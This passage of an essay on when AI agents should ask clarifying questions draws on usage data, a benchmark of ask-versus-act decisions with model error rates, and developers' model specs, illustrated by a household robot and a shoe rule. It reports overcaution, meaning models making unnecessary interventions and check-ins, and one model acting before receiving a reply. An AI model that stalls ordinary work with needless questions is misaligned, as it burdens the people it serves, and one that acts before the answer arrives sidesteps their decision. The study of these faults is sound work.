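The 32% is the closest measure here of questions the agent should have asked. Some of those users supplied information that a question would have brought out earlier, but others corrected mistakes that no question would have prevented. None of the agent's common reasons for stopping was to find out why the user wanted something. Claude sorted the stops into these categories, and Anthropic cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

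By default, Claude Code asks users to approve every action. Newer users switched to fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted Claude rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as growing trust, with people approving less in advance and stepping in when something goes wrong. But automatic approval would also rise if users got tired of the requests, and these figures are consistent with either explanation. Either way, if a household robot asks permission for everything, people may switch off all its questions, including the few that matter.

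### A benchmark for unnecessary questions

Usage data can't easily show whether a question was necessary, because nobody knows what the agent would have done without it. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, therefore wrote problems in which a program can calculate the right decision. The problems involve dividing objects, scheduling meetings, choosing an apartment for a group, and matching people with one another. In each, the uncertainty is about someone's preferences, the group's objective, or whether any solution satisfies the constraints.

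The rule for preferences starts from every complete ranking that fits what people have said:

shared actions = the actions that are acceptable under all of those rankings.

If at least one action is acceptable under every ranking, the model should take one. If each ranking has an acceptable action but they have none in common, the model should ask about the preference that determines which action to take. The same rule applies to objectives. If no action satisfies the constraints, more information about preferences won't help, and the model should "relax" the problem by proposing the least disruptive permitted change.

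When a guest arrives in muddy hard-soled shoes, the robot should act without asking the reason for the shoe rule. It should ask when the visitor wears an ankle brace, because only her case depends on the reason. A third visitor might arrive at a house that allows no outdoor footwear wearing a surgical boot that can't come off. Asking why the rule exists won't get this visitor to the table, but the robot could suggest a cover for the boot.

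The problems come in pairs that share the same kind of uncertainty but have opposite answers about whether to intervene. A model that always intervened could get at most half the decisions right, and it would never get both problems in a pair right.

GPT-6 Astra made 92.6% of decisions correctly on 4,320 problems and got both twins right in 85.6% of pairs. Most of its errors were unnecessary interventions, as were most of Claude Sonnet 5's.

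| Model | Errors where it should have acted | Errors where it should have asked or proposed a change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 303 of 2,160 (14%) | 18 of 2,160 (0.8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 468 of 2,160 (22%) | 83 of 2,160 (4%) |

The opposite error occurred in a separate test, where models had to intervene, wait for a reply and then choose a final action. Astra completed 99% of these tasks, but Claude often supplied an action before receiving the reply.

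Instructions about how to answer made a surprisingly large difference. When Li and colleagues specified what a reply had to contain, models made better decisions and wrote tidier replies. The models did even better when they also had to give evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference.

| Model | Both twins right, original instructions | With required content spelled out | With evidence as well |
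|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 85.7% | 89.2% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.4% | 91.6% | 94.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.1% | 81.7% | 88.7% |

By comparison, reminding the models that they could intervene helped only slightly. A household robot could copy the more successful method by writing down what it would do under each possible reason before it asks, and not asking if the action is always the same.

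The benchmark's rule calls for asking more often than the value of information justifies, because it ignores how likely each reason is. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that the reason is dirt, and puts custom at 0.6% and noise at 0.4%. For the visitor with the brace, knowing the reason is then worth only 0.14, so the robot shouldn't accept a penalty of 1 to find out. Under the benchmark's rule it should still ask, since no single action is best under all three reasons. The scores therefore measure whether a model can recognize that an answer would change nothing, but not whether it can tell when a useful answer isn't worth the trouble of asking.

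### Customs people shouldn't have to defend

Being asked to justify an ordinary custom can be unpleasant even if the answer takes five seconds. Few hosts expect to defend their shoe rule at home, and the question can sound like a complaint. The burden would also be uneven, because a robot asks most where it is least certain, usually in homes whose customs were rare in its training data. A family that has just moved to the country might have to explain itself every day, while its neighbours are never asked.

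People often avoid asking by assuming that a norm has a reason. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith, et al., 2026) gives the example of an airline that tells its customer-service assistant not to discuss the weather. A new employee would probably guess that the airline doesn't want to seem to be predicting delays, and would follow the instruction without asking. Claude should likewise follow a company's unexplained instructions if there could plausibly be a legitimate business reason for them, but give less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm increases.

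A robot can treat a shoe rule the same way, as most guests do. But a plausible guess about the host's reason is only enough for following the rule. If the robot treats its guess as the host's actual reason, it may allow clean shoes that the host would have refused.

Some reasons are also private. A household might keep shoes outside because a child is having chemotherapy, because of its faith, or because it can't afford to replace the carpet. If the robot asks why in front of a guest, the host has to reveal the reason, refuse to answer, or make something up, and an invented reason will mislead the robot too. If the robot instead asks whether the guest may keep her shoes on, the host can decide without explaining why.

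The robot must also be careful about disclosing a reason once it has learned it. Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, describes a case from OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec in which a user asks ChatGPT to write to colleagues about changing restaurants, and ChatGPT should not mention a pregnancy that the user confided in another conversation. Similarly, a robot that knows about the chemotherapy can use that knowledge to decide what to allow indoors, while telling guests only that the household doesn't wear shoes inside.

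### What developers tell their models

Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation of a request, without taking it too literally or assuming too much about what the person "really" wants, and should ask in cases of "genuine ambiguity". But the constitution also lists unnecessary check-ins and clarifying questions on simple agentic tasks among the faults that make Claude annoying and less useful. Sometimes Claude can satisfy both interpretations without asking. Suppose a company has told Claude to reply only in formal English, and a user writes in French. The company may have been thinking only about formality, so Claude might reply formally in both languages.

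OpenAI's advice has developed over several versions. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the early guideline "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". A version from OpenAI (2025) gives the example of an assistant that is told "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should work out which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants.

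The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec gives more attention to purpose. According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model should follow both the letter and the spirit of its instructions and, if it can, cover several readings of an ambiguous request. It should check with people who might not endorse their own request on reflection, and otherwise seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative. It may predict what someone would decide after more thought, but it must not treat that prediction as a decision the person has already made. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) also reports new defaults on following relevant social norms.

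Both companies use phrases such as "more than necessary", which leave the threshold to the model's judgement. Their documents also describe intended behaviour, and a model's actual behaviour may fall short of it. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes OpenAI's admission that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

Stating an assumption is a useful compromise between asking and staying silent. The robot might tell the host, "I'll ask her to take her shoes off unless you'd rather I didn't." A host who agrees doesn't have to reply. But the host has to hear the robot in time to object, and this approach has the same weaknesses as acting first and relying on correction.

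### Alternatives to a live question

For an ordinary guest, the best default is still to follow the norm they observe. The worst likely result is that their feet get cold, which hardly justifies asking for the reason behind the norm.

The robot can sometimes find a likely reason in writing, without disturbing anyone. If the lease forbids hard soles after ten in the evening, noise is a more likely reason for the household's rule about shoes. But that would be the landlord's reason, and the household may have a different one.

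The robot can save up any questions it has. Suppose each interruption subtracts 0.8 and each question subtracts another 0.2. Asking five questions on separate occasions then subtracts 5, but asking them all together on Sunday subtracts only 1.8. The visitor with the brace can't wait until Sunday, though. With a prepared list, the robot also can't use the first answer to choose the second question unless it revises the list as it goes, and a long list may bring back the problem of careless answers.

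If the robot stores an answer, it can use it on later visits instead of asking again. It should record who gave the answer, when, and about which case, because the neighbour may move away or another resident may disagree. Mowshowitz reports that, under OpenAI's new guidance on memory, models should use what they remember without overgeneralizing from it or letting it override the details of a request. So the robot shouldn't treat a host's "yes" to one guest with a brace as permission for everyone.

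Storing reasons can conflict with privacy. The robot could record only "no outdoor shoes, even clean ones", so that nobody could learn about the chemotherapy from its memory. But then it would have no reason to warn the host about a guest with a cough.

An irreversible act calls for more caution. Suppose the host asks the robot to throw out the worn-out shoes in the hall. One cracked pair has stood by the door for years, and nobody moves it. The robot is 95% sure the pair is rubbish, but the shoes could have belonged to the host's late grandfather. In this invented example, a live question subtracts 1, and adding a question to Sunday's list subtracts 0.2.

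| What the robot does | If the shoes are rubbish (0.95) | If they are a keepsake (0.05) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throws them away | 1 | −100 | −4.05 |
| Leaves them where they are, as everyone else does | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Puts them in a labelled box in the cupboard | 0.8 | −2 | 0.66 |
| Interrupts the host, then does as told | 0 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Leaves them and asks on Sunday, then does as told | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.75 |

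Throwing the shoes away is the worst choice, even though the robot is almost certainly right about them. Asking on Sunday is best, but the box is nearly as good and doesn't require anyone to answer a question. If adding the question to Sunday's list subtracted more than 0.29, the box would be better. Asking immediately would make sense only if the decision couldn't wait, for example because the rubbish lorry was outside and the host wanted the hall cleared today.

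Such decisions seem to be rare in agents' current work. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on Claude, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent that asked only before those actions would ask once in every 125 actions. Nearly half the sample came from software engineering, where an agent can often restore an earlier version of a file, so the share could be higher for a robot that handles people's belongings.
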